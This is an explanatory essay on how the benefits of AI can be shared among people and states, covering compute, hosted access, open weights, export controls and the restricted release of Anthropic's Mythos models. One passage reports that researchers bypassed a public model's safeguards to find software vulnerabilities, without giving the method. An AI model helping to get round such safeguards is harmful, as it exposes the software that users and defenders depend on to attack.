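# Sharing the Benefits of Advanced Technology: What Can Be Distributed among People and States, and by What Criteria

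## What does it mean to share the benefits of a technology?

Benefit sharing is the deliberate effort to spread the gains of a technology to people or countries that would otherwise get them late or not at all. It can mean giving away a design, paying for machines, opening a service to people who could not afford it, or passing on part of the profits. Governments and companies now discuss it mostly in connection with artificial intelligence (AI), but inventors had to decide whether to share their work long before computers existed. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a philosophical defence of wide sharing, begins with two inventors who made opposite choices.

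In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the obstetric forceps, an instrument for delivering a child in a complicated birth. The alternatives at the time were often fatal Caesarean sections, attempts to break the mother's pubic bone, and dangerous late terminations. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect its business, hiding them in bags and under surgical drapes even during operations. Other doctors had to wait until 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device he had invented. They adopted it within a decade.

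Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, chose differently in 1959. Its engineer Nils Bohlin had noticed that simpler seat belts let the body pitch forward and twist in a crash, and he invented the three-point belt to prevent this. The new belt halved the rate of injury in accidents and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third. Volvo filed an "open" patent, which let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties, and the belt spread quickly around the world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that it has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Only some of those lives can be credited to the open patent, since other carmakers might have bought licences or designed belts of their own some years later. Volvo's decision probably brought the belt into wide use sooner, whereas the Chamberlens' secrecy delayed the spread of their invention.

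Volvo let others copy its seat belt design, but a driver still had to buy a car with the belt in it to benefit. This distinction matters to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, on grounds ranging from human rights to the luck of birthplace. They define material benefit as goods or services that a person is in a position to enjoy, as opposed to an opportunity that depends on further conditions. People may receive it directly by using the technology, indirectly through a state or another intermediary, or as a share of the financial returns. Ordinary markets can also satisfy the claim, provided that prices do not keep people out. Benefit sharing is a narrower idea that applies where markets would be slow or would leave people out.

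### Four questions for any scheme

Distributive justice is the branch of philosophy concerned with who should have how much of what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, its principles vary mainly in what they treat as relevant, who the recipients are, and the basis for setting shares. The entry groups income and welfare, in the sense of well-being, under the first of these. A government can pay out income but not well-being, so anyone designing a real scheme has to treat the two separately, which leaves four questions to answer.

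1. What does the giver hand over? It has to be a transferable good, something that one party can pass to another, such as money, machines or the use of a service.
2. By what metric does the scheme compare recipients? The metric is the measure of how well off they are for purposes of justice, and the usual candidates are resources, welfare and capability.
3. Which distributive rule applies? A scheme might aim at equality, give priority to the worst off, guarantee everyone a minimum, or reward people in proportion to their contribution.
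4. Who are the recipients? They might be individual people, or they might be states.

The second and third questions are easy to confuse. *Capabilities versus Resources* (Kelleher 2013) distinguishes between a metric, which specifies which goods matter to justice, and a rule, which specifies how a population should divide those goods. "Equality" alone is only a rule, and no one can apply it without specifying what should be equal. Once the designers of a scheme have both a metric and a rule, they can choose an allocation criterion, the fact about a recipient that determines how much that recipient gets. If the metric is income and the rule is priority to the worst off, the criterion is low income.

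Suppose two planners have $10 billion to share between two countries, one with 10 million inhabitants and the other with 90 million. They agree to hand over money, to measure each recipient's position in money, and to divide the fund equally. One planner counts states as the recipients and gives each country $5 billion, which is $500 per person in the small country and about $56 in the large one. The other counts people and gives everyone $100, so the large country receives nine times as much as the small one. The planners differ only on the fourth question, who the recipients are, but the first plan provides five times as much per person in the small country as the second. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list this choice among the open problems of sharing AI's gains. They also ask whether the least developed states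 should get more, which would change the rule for dividing the fund but not necessarily the recipients.

### Which goods can change hands

In *Distributional Justice*, the economist Hilde Bojer (2005) limits the subject to economic goods, meaning goods that are both scarce and transferable. In her chapter *Economic goods*, a good is scarce if somebody wants more of it and can get it only by giving up some other good. Where there is plenty for everyone, no question of fair shares comes up. A good is transferable if it can be taken from one person and given to another. Money is the plainest case, since it is easy to move and buys a large class of other things, but Bojer also includes the schooling and health care that governments provide in kind, and unpaid work such as child care.

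Health, intelligence, musical talent and happiness cannot be distributed, because nobody can move them from one person to another. The same is true of welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and of capability, the economist Amartya Sen's term for what a person is really able to do or be. A capability depends on the person, her goods and the conditions around her, and a donor can transfer only the goods.

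Welfare and capability can nonetheless determine how much of something else each person should receive. Bojer (2016), in *Hjelpemidler i moralfilosofisk perspektiv*, a memo for a Norwegian committee on assistive devices, gives the example of emergency rations. A pregnant woman may need more food than other people, so if the aim is for everyone to be equally able to eat enough, she should get a larger ration of rice. Rice is the transferable good, capability is the metric and equality is the rule. Her pregnancy is a conversion factor, a condition that affects how much a person gains from a given good, and it serves as the allocation criterion.

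A planner could use welfare in the same way. To make people equally content, she would have to give them different sums of money, because their tastes differ and the same sum satisfies some people more than others. Bojer rejects this policy, partly because it would reward people for having expensive tastes. Philosophers still argue over which metric is best. They disagree about which differences between people ought to count, and they would still disagree if contentment could be distributed directly.

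Bojer's 2005 book deals with justice inside one nation state and sets aside distribution between nations. Her definition of the goods applies well enough internationally, since a dollar or a machine is as transferable abroad as at home. Her account of who distributes them is harder to apply, because she makes the state responsible and says that anyone who demands just distribution must accept that the state has the power to carry it out. No authority has that power over all countries, so international sharing depends largely on what governments and companies will agree to.

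Economists also distinguish goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one user's use takes it away from others, and excludable if its holder can keep others out. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the economist Paul Romer's work illustrates rivalry with factories. Only one factory at a time can use a particular machine or trained engineer, but any number can use the same idea at once. Laws and institutions can still make an idea excludable. Public goods are neither rival nor excludable, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count the world's shared scientific knowledge among them.

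The forceps themselves were rival, since two surgeons could not use the same pair at once, but the design was non-rival. Every surgeon in Europe could have used it without leaving the Chamberlens with fewer forceps. It was excludable only because the family hid it. Volvo could have excluded others through its patent but chose not to. Giving away a non-rival good leaves the giver with as much of the good as before, but often with less income from it, and the Chamberlens were protecting that income.

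### What there is to share in AI

AI also combines rival and non-rival goods, and distinguishing them requires a few terms. An AI model is software that has learned patterns from data. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers build it as a network of simple processing units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, and train it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. These connection strengths, called weights, are a very large set of numbers that encode what the model has learned. Developers store the weights as files, and anyone who has the files can copy them.

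Training consumes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. The main stage of training a large model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Running the finished model to answer questions, which engineers call inference, also requires compute. Models that work through a problem in explicit steps before answering need more compute per question than models that answer at once.

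People usually use AI models as part of an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, filters and web access. GPT-5 is a model, for instance, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. The most capable systems at any given time are called frontier systems.

Developers can let outsiders use a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on its owner's servers, and users send it requests over the internet, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Some arrangements fall between fully open and fully closed. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency, and risk in open-weight models* gives the examples of a developer who publishes the code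 for running a model but keeps the weights, and another who releases the weights under a restrictive licence.

Chips are rival because a chip working on one person's request cannot serve another's at the same time. Weights are non-rival because copying them leaves the original intact, though a developer can make them excludable by keeping the files on its own servers. Hosted access is partly rival because serving more users does not use up the weights but can use up the available chips.

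### Three kinds of sharing and three motives

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), sort proposals for international sharing by the stage of production the shared good comes from.

Development resources are the compute, skilled people, data, and information about training methods that go into making and adapting AI. States could pool computers as they have pooled money for particle physics at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, or a donor could subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. Access to systems means use of the finished product, through subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries, or open-weight release. Financial proceeds are a share of the money made from AI. A company might pay them out of its profits, a government might tax AI firms and enlarge its aid budget, or an international fund might hold shares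 in the firms and distribute the dividends.

Different kinds of benefit reach different people first. Cash can go straight to the people most in need. Chips and training programmes go first to AI developers in the recipient country, and other citizens gain later from what those developers build. Access to AI systems helps people who already have a device, a connection and some skill, but about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet.

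Calls for sharing have three motives. The first is economic growth and development in low- and middle-income countries. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A leading AI state may want allies, export markets, or a way to give other countries a reason to adopt common safety standards. It may also hope that a promised share of the gains will persuade a rival not to race.

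Development resources best serve self-determination because they let a country build its own systems. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary of the GovAI report of the same title, warn that money may do little for this aim. Hosted access arguably does even less, since the owner can withdraw it. Open-weight models help more, and the Indian government has made them a core part of its programme for home-grown AI applications.

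Economic growth is the goal that money, access and resources can all serve. Money is the most flexible because recipients can spend it on AI or on something they need more. Access to a frontier system lets local firms build products on it without their country having to pay to develop one. Resources can support new local industries, though chips are of limited use without engineers, data and electricity.

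Sharing access is the easiest form of benefit sharing to reconcile with geopolitical aims. A state that finances foreign purchases of its own companies' AI wins them customers as well as goodwill. The Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million for such purchases between January 2020 and September 2023, a tiny sum by the industry's standards, but such financing serves the interests of both the state and the companies. Sharing resources is harder to reconcile with these aims. Chips or know-how could narrow the gap between a leading state and its rival, and Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which a narrower gap leads the laggard to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing money seems less likely to have this effect, provided the recipient does not spend it on chips.

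A single scheme can also serve one motive for sharing and undermine another. Suppose that a leading state offers a poorer country cheap compute on condition that its developers use only the leading state's cloud companies. The poorer country may grow faster, but it also becomes dependent on a supplier that can change the terms, which defeats the aim of self-determination. The leading state may have made the offer to create that dependence. There is a precedent in climate policy, where many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism carried restrictive intellectual-property clauses that made it hard for recipient countries to adapt the green technologies to local conditions.

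## What is handed over when computing power or access to a frontier system is shared?

How much control a donor keeps depends on what it gives. A government that ships chips abroad has little control over them once they arrive. A company that lets foreigners use a model on its own servers can change the price, the usage limits or the list of permitted users at any time. Rented computing time and prepaid credits fall somewhere in between.

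### Chips, cloud time and credits

Owning chips gives a recipient the most freedom. A donor can buy and ship graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most AI work. The recipient can then use them to train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an application, and this flexibility is one reason Dennis and colleagues consider compute attractive to share. But running the chips requires a data centre with steady power, cooling and fast connections between chips, as well as engineers to maintain it. Engineers can be as scarce as chips, and reportedly only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

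Renting shifts much of this burden to a cloud company, which owns the data centre and sells time on it. Recipients avoid tying up money in hardware that is hard to resell, and they can rent more or less computing time as their needs change. Technically advanced users can rent direct control of the machines and run their own software on them. A small firm that only wants to build an application can rent a platform with the tools already set up.

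A credit is a prepaid claim on a provider's services, worth a stated sum at the provider's prices. If the provider is also the donor, the gift usually costs it less than the face value, because it gives up chip time rather than cash. The provider can also reduce what the credit buys by raising its prices.

Chips, cloud time and cloud credits are rival goods, and a donor can split a thousand chips, or a month's use of them, in any proportion. For most purposes, this makes compute almost as easy to divide as money. Training a frontier system is the exception, because it needs so many chips working together. If a donor divided a large stock equally among a hundred countries, each might be able to adapt and run models but not to train a leading one.

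### Hosted access

Hosted access is a service, so the recipient gets nothing it can keep. According to *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), the user avoids the cost and trouble of running the infrastructure, but may be unable to adapt the model to private data and has little control over updates. An update can change how reliably the user's own software works if it is built on the model.

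The owner sets the price of the service and how much of it each user may use. Owners usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. They also limit free use. In January 2025, for example, Google capped free use of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model at 50 requests a day.

The owner can also watch what users do. When the American company Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it kept customers' data for 30 days so its staff could investigate misuse, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, screened requests and blocked those that appeared to seek help with hacking. The owner can also end the service for one user or for all users.

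The table compares the four goods.

| | Rival? | Can the recipient resell it? | Can the giver take it back? | Dangerous if misused? | Useless without what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes, unless export rules forbid it | Hardly, once they arrive | Yes, and the owner can use them out of sight | Power, cooling, networks, engineers, data |
| Cloud time | Yes | Partly, by running services for others | Yes | Yes, but the provider can check what sort of job is running | A connection, engineers, data |
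| Credits | Yes, each buys something only once | Only if the issuer allows it | Yes, until the recipient spends them | As much as the service they buy | A provider with spare capacity, and whatever its service needs |
| Hosted access | Partly, since it uses up chip time but not weights | Partly, through products built on it | Yes, at once | Depends on the model and its safeguards | A device, a connection and some skill |

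Chips are the hardest of these goods to take back or monitor, so a giver who fears misuse will prefer to offer hosted access, while a recipient who fears being cut off will want chips. Engineers might reduce this conflict by building controls into future chips that limit how the chips can be used after delivery. Dennis and colleagues think such controls still need a great deal of research. They also warn that monitoring conditions of this sort could keep recipients from using shared compute for their own goals.

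### Who gets these goods now

People mostly get compute and hosted access by paying for them. At the start of 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide, and a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries. For software developers, who pay by the token, sending a million tokens to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost about $18, or roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

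Token prices were falling quickly at the time, but the newest models can cost far more. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the same exchange cost $150. By the same income figures, that is about three quarters of a month's GDP per person in India and well over a month's in Ethiopia.

Few buyers were offered that price, because Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted it to organisations that could use it for defence. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100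 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Split evenly among the first fifty or so participants, the full $100 million would have come to about $2 million each, or around $500,000 if all the later invitees had joined and the total had stayed the same.

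The criterion for access here was defensive need combined with trust. Income hardly mattered, and some of the richest companies in the world got access first because billions of people rely on their software. Someone in Lagos with an old phone had no claim to the model by this criterion, but she still stood to gain when the makers of her phone's software repaired a flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Protecting people like her seems one of the better reasons for giving a scarce good to the already rich, provided that the repairs reach everybody.

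Who gets what also depends on nationality. By January 2025, the United States was already controlling exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and Japan and the Netherlands were helping to enforce the controls. Rules it proposed that month would limit exports of advanced chips to certain countries and attach conditions to exports of advanced model weights. A limit by country treats all buyers in that country alike unless regulators make exceptions.

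In June 2026 the US government applied the same criterion to hosted access. On 9 June Anthropic had released one model in two versions: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for Glasswing partners. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national immediately, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

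The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

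The Standard's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* reports that the government approved a list of more than 100 companies and institutions on 26 June. Their non-American staff no longer needed an export licence, but organisations off the list still did. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies. Sam Altman, who heads Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, favoured safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

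The episode showed that nationality is harder to apply as a criterion than payment, because most sellers have never asked customers for a passport. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they now need internal checks on their users' nationality.

Restricted release has since spread to other developers. Google first offered its Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) compares this practice to the arms market, with its lists of authorised buyers. The article also points out that restriction protects a developer's lead over its competitors, and that outsiders cannot audit how companies choose who gets access.

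### What other governments asked for and what they got

Almost all the early users of Mythos Preview were American. Politico interviewed officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. According to The Decoder's account of those interviews, only Germany's agency had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test the model. In mid-May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that European banks, software companies and governments could not check their defences against Mythos Preview.

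After lobbying from the European Union, Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. They were still negotiating its type and scope when the June order came. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), but not the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September. In *UE obține acces la Mythos 5, cel mai puternic model AI*, Sfrijan (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that OpenAI had already given ENISA access to its most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra.

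Britain had better access at first. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, received Mythos Preview in April. But in September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute too, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute said that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

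Press reports then claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, later announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name all of them. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

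Other allies wanted more warning and more access. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates from national AI safety institutes, meeting in Seoul, called for the US government to share relevant information earlier, before it imposes similar restrictions. G7 leaders discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to leading American models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicts that these discussions will heighten fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries inside the scheme and those outside it.

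Being an American ally clearly helped in getting access to Mythos, but that access was narrow and did not include the newest version. ENISA and the British institute got models to test, which is of some use to a country's banks and hospitals but does not give them access to the model. The governments in these negotiations were also wealthy and had specialist agencies and some standing in Washington. A poor country would have neither, and it would have little to bargain with if access depended on alliance.

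### Subsidies and pools for compute

Subsidised compute may be a more realistic request for a poorer country. The largest scheme with a published size is India's, which makes 38,000 GPUs available at reduced rates. In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, and Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation, call this a meaningful step but want countries to go further. They compare two engineers working on the same farming forecast for West Africa. The one in London can try a new version every thirty minutes, while the one in Lagos may wait days between runs.

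Whether India's scheme is large depends on its purpose. Together, its 38,000 processors would fall at the low end of what developers use to train one leading model. Divided among universities and young companies, they could support many smaller projects, which is probably the better use of them.

Gill and Dhar's model for international sharing is the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which links 170 computing centres in 42 countries and gives more than 12,000 scientists near-immediate access to data from the particle accelerator at CERN. It runs millions of tasks a day. They attribute its success to its members' years of investment in common protocols, user verification and operating rules, as well as in machines. A researcher in Accra can make little use of processors in Hyderabad until somebody has agreed who may log in, whose job runs first and who may see the results.

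The comparison is limited because AI developers compete with one another, often hold data they cannot share, and would each want to use the compute first, whereas physicists on the grid study data from the same experiments and want one another's results. A shared pool of AI compute would therefore need an explicit criterion for dividing its time. Dennis and colleagues suggest two: where applicants are based, and whether they intend to use the compute to benefit low- and middle-income countries. The second requires someone to judge applicants' intentions and check up on them later. The public computing programmes that the United States, Britain and the EU run or are building avoid this problem by serving mainly their own researchers, but Dennis and colleagues worry that such programmes may widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

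At a 2026 summit of BRICS+, the enlarged group of emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, China's President Xi Jinping suggested that members pool compute, share foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and train people together. As described in a Hindustan Times editorial, the proposal does not specify a number of processors. The editorial likens using closed American models to renting, and using open-weight models to owning with higher infrastructure costs. It finds the Chinese offer compelling on those grounds but distrusts China as the lead partner, whose laws require models to align with state objectives. It prefers a framework from India and France that centres on open-access infrastructure and privacy-protecting data sharing.

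A global fund could pay for compute or for applications. Dennis and colleagues outline one, inspired by Gavi, which subsidises vaccines for poorer countries. AI developers, leading AI states and philanthropists would finance it, and it would give grants towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They do not say how large the fund would be. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI for development in Africa. That is less than the combined value of Anthropic's credits for Glasswing, up to $100 million, and its $4 million in donations.

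Without outside money, most developing countries will find large compute programmes hard to afford. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian notes that public debt is already high in much of the developing world and sees a better opportunity in adopting AI than in costly industrial policy. If so, hosted access and cheap cloud time would be more useful to these countries than chips, at least for now.

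### Might markets spread access anyway?

If ordinary trade will soon bring AI to everyone, deliberate sharing wastes money. In early 2025 there was already fairly good evidence that trade would do this. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, hundreds of millions of times, and prices per token were falling. Most people can also benefit from a model without building one.

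Events in 2026 give the argument some further support. Mythos Preview came out for selected partners in April, and by June Anthropic was selling the general public Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the successor to Mythos Preview. For most uses, the public waited about two months, less time than any aid programme takes.

But a system can be available in a country without being widely used there. In 2023 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online, against around 90% in Europe and the Americas, and women in the region were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Sellers could close part of the gap by charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. Dennis and colleagues knew of no leading AI developer that had done so by January 2025. They suspect that some companies were already selling below cost to attract users and had little room to cut prices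 further. They also note that customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price.

Sharp and colleagues add that markets may spread a basic service widely and still leave large differences at the top. They distinguish between whether a person can get an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user), how good the agent is, and how many she can run. Competition tends to lower the price of a basic agent, but a company that can pay for a thousand excellent agents working in parallel keeps its advantage.

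So the objection applies only to some schemes. A donor who paid for chatbot subscriptions in places where people already use free versions would achieve little. Internet connections, devices and compute for local developers are a better use of the money, because markets have been slow to supply them where incomes are low.

### Danger of misuse as an allocation criterion

The second objection is that wider access spreads dangerous uses along with good ones. Advanced systems may help people attack computer networks, run intrusive surveillance or develop biological weapons. The harm would cross borders, and poorer countries are less able to respond. Sharing compute could also bring more developers into competition at the frontier, and some might skip safety tests to keep up. Dennis and colleagues accept that in some cases these harms could outweigh the benefits.

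If so, the chance that a recipient will misuse a good is a legitimate reason to give that recipient less of it. Unlike need or contribution, which can justify a larger share, the risk of misuse can only justify a smaller one. The reduction protects third parties rather than correcting the recipient's own position.

A giver can respond to the danger by turning away risky recipients or by changing what it shares. Anthropic did both with its June release. Vetted defenders got Mythos 5, while everyone else got the same model behind safeguards. Anthropic expected the safeguards to interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes over harmless requests. The classifier it added after the Amazon report blocks more harmless work during ordinary coding. The company inconveniences all users slightly so that it can exclude fewer of them.

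The US order instead excluded people by nationality, which is a very rough guide to who is dangerous. It covered Anthropic engineers and the cyber defenders of allied countries, but would not have stopped an American criminal. Chatham House argues that such restrictions will not fully prevent the technology from spreading, and that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence all governments need in a shared crisis.

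Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries might misuse the systems, and no American agency can vet every customer abroad. Safeguards also sometimes fail. Anthropic itself says that it is probably impossible to block all ways around them, and that someone will likely find a general method of bypassing them in time. These risks are a good reason to keep the version with fewer safeguards away from strangers, but they do much less to justify cutting off the public version, especially over a technique that weaker models could match.

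The objection applies more strongly to sharing chips, since their owner can use them unobserved. Cloud providers can at least classify the jobs on their machines and look for signs that someone is training a high-risk model. Donors who want to avoid the problem can fund narrow applications in health or farming, where misuse is a smaller worry.

### Dependence on revocable access

Dennis and colleagues described the third objection before anyone could point to a case. A country could build its public services on a foreign model, and the state that controls the model could then threaten to withdraw it unless the country adopts some policy. The leading state could also restrict a technology that would have spread through trade anyway, and then present easing the restriction as a gift.

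The June order's stated reason was national security, and nothing in it suggests that Washington wanted concessions. It also cut off Americans, though unintentionally. The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept running. A health ministry that had relied on a model for three years would have been much worse off. Sharp and colleagues expect this kind of dependence to be most harmful to people with few alternatives, because they rely on the service most. They also foresee states exporting weaker versions of agents while keeping the best at home.

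One reply is that suppliers often offer only revocable access. Anthropic was very unlikely to give ENISA a copy of Mythos 5 to keep. If the company could not have withdrawn access, it would probably have refused to grant it, and the EU would have had nothing to test. Recipients can also reduce the risk of losing access by using several suppliers, as ENISA did, although this helps less when all the suppliers answer to the same government. Owning chips and running open-weight models protects better against that risk but costs more.

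Better rules would also help. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. A recipient state could similarly ask for an agreement that requires published grounds for withdrawal, a period of notice, and continued service for hospitals during a dispute. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, since no court can compel a powerful state to keep it. It would still help by making a sudden withdrawal more embarrassing and perhaps rarer, though it would give the recipient less security than owning the machines.

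### A guaranteed minimum of access

Price, vetting and nationality determine who gets access first, but not whether anyone may be left with none. Sharp and colleagues propose universal availability as a threshold condition, under which everyone should be able to get an AI agent, especially where people need one to reach services and opportunities. If a tax office designs its procedures around agents, for example, citizens without one are at a disadvantage they didn't choose.

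A stronger idea, universal basic agency, treats access to AI agents as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, an all-purpose means that people have reason to want whatever their other aims. Formal availability would then not be enough. People would need an agent good enough to be useful and the ability to use it, though others could still have better agents or more of them. Everyone would be guaranteed this minimum, either through hosted access or through the money to buy it.

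Setting the level of this minimum is difficult, and Sharp and colleagues leave it open. A fixed standard would be enough for some tasks, such as filling in a benefits form, where an agent that does the job correctly remains good enough even when richer people buy better ones. But if a tenant's agent negotiates with a landlord's, the outcome depends on how the two compare, and a minimum that was adequate last year may be of little use after the landlord upgrades. A guaranteed minimum that covered such contests would have to rise as frontier systems improve, and its cost could rise too.

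It is also unclear who should provide the service. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones, but Sharp and colleagues note that government-led digital services have a mixed record. They also warn that guaranteeing access through one provider could lock users in and weaken competition. Relying on a foreign provider adds a further risk. If a government had met its guarantee with Fable 5 alone, its citizens would have had no agent for more than two weeks in June 2026.

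## Why can software and model weights not be shared out like other goods?

A government that feared losing hosted access could ask the developer for the model's weights instead. The weights are a file that costs very little to copy, which makes them easy to give but also means the donor soon loses control of who has them. With chips, a donor can decide how many each country gets and which countries get none.

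### Nothing to divide and nothing to take back

Because weights are non-rival, a developer that sends them to ten governments could send them to an eleventh without making anyone else's copy worse. Finished weights are hardly an economic good by Bojer's definition, since they are not scarce and sending them takes nothing away from the giver. Training used scarce chips and engineers' time, but the amount used is the same whether one country gets the file or all of them do.

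The choice of distributive rule makes little difference for software and model weights, because everyone gets a copy under both equality and priority to the worst off. The giver can still send the file to some people sooner, or keep it from others, but withholding it leaves no more for anyone else.

Withholding a file is also difficult, because the first recipients can pass it on. Suppose a developer sends the weights of a dangerous model to 200 carefully chosen organisations, each with a 1% chance per year of leaking them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 50 organisations it is still about 40%. Criteria such as trust and nationality can therefore determine only who gets the file first. If the developer hosts the model instead, an approved user who shares a password gives away only the use of an account, which the developer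 can close.

The developer also cannot recall the file. It would have to find every copy and confirm that each holder had deleted it, which is hopeless for a model like Llama 2 that has been downloaded hundreds of millions of times. If the developer discovers a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old version.

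### What a one-terabyte file needs

A model file does nothing until a computer runs it, but it is easy to store and download. If a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive that costs roughly $100. Downloading it takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, or about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second.

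Running the model costs far more, because the chips normally have to hold the whole file in fast memory. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least six. An operator would more likely use a standard server with eight, which leaves room for the text that users send and receive. When Nvidia announced this generation of chips in 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price at $30,000 to $40,000 each. Eight would therefore cost $240,000 to $320,000, or 2,400 to 3,200 times the price of the drive, and the recipient still has to buy the rest of the server. The server draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, which would use about $12,000 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

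Buyers can spend less by using Nvidia's later B300, which has more memory, so four can hold the file. Engineers can also store each parameter in half a byte, which reduces quality somewhat but lets the model fit on three B200s. Sharing one server among many people also lowers the cost per person. If it served 10,000 regular users, the eight chips would cost $24 to $32 per user. A health ministry might manage that, but a single rural clinic could not.

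Free model weights are therefore worth most to people who already have the hardware to run them or can afford to rent it. *You cannot download a data centre* (Sadki, 2026) advises health ministries on this basis. Sadki thinks that owning the hardware is out of reach for most developing countries, but that they can still control which model they use.

Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues' *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a report from the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank, takes a similar view. It examines what would make an AI system a digital public good, an official label for open technology that serves development. At the time of the report, no AI system had received the label. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, distinguishes how a system is licensed from whom it benefits. A system can have an open licence and still be useless to most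 people, because others hold the data, the computers and the expertise.

### Know-how outside the file

Expertise is harder to send than a file because much of it is unwritten. The economist David Teece measured the cost of sending it in *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms* (1977), a study of 26 chemical, petroleum refining and machinery projects in which companies transferred manufacturing technology to another country. Economists had often assumed that a company could pass on existing technology for almost nothing, as if blueprints were enough.

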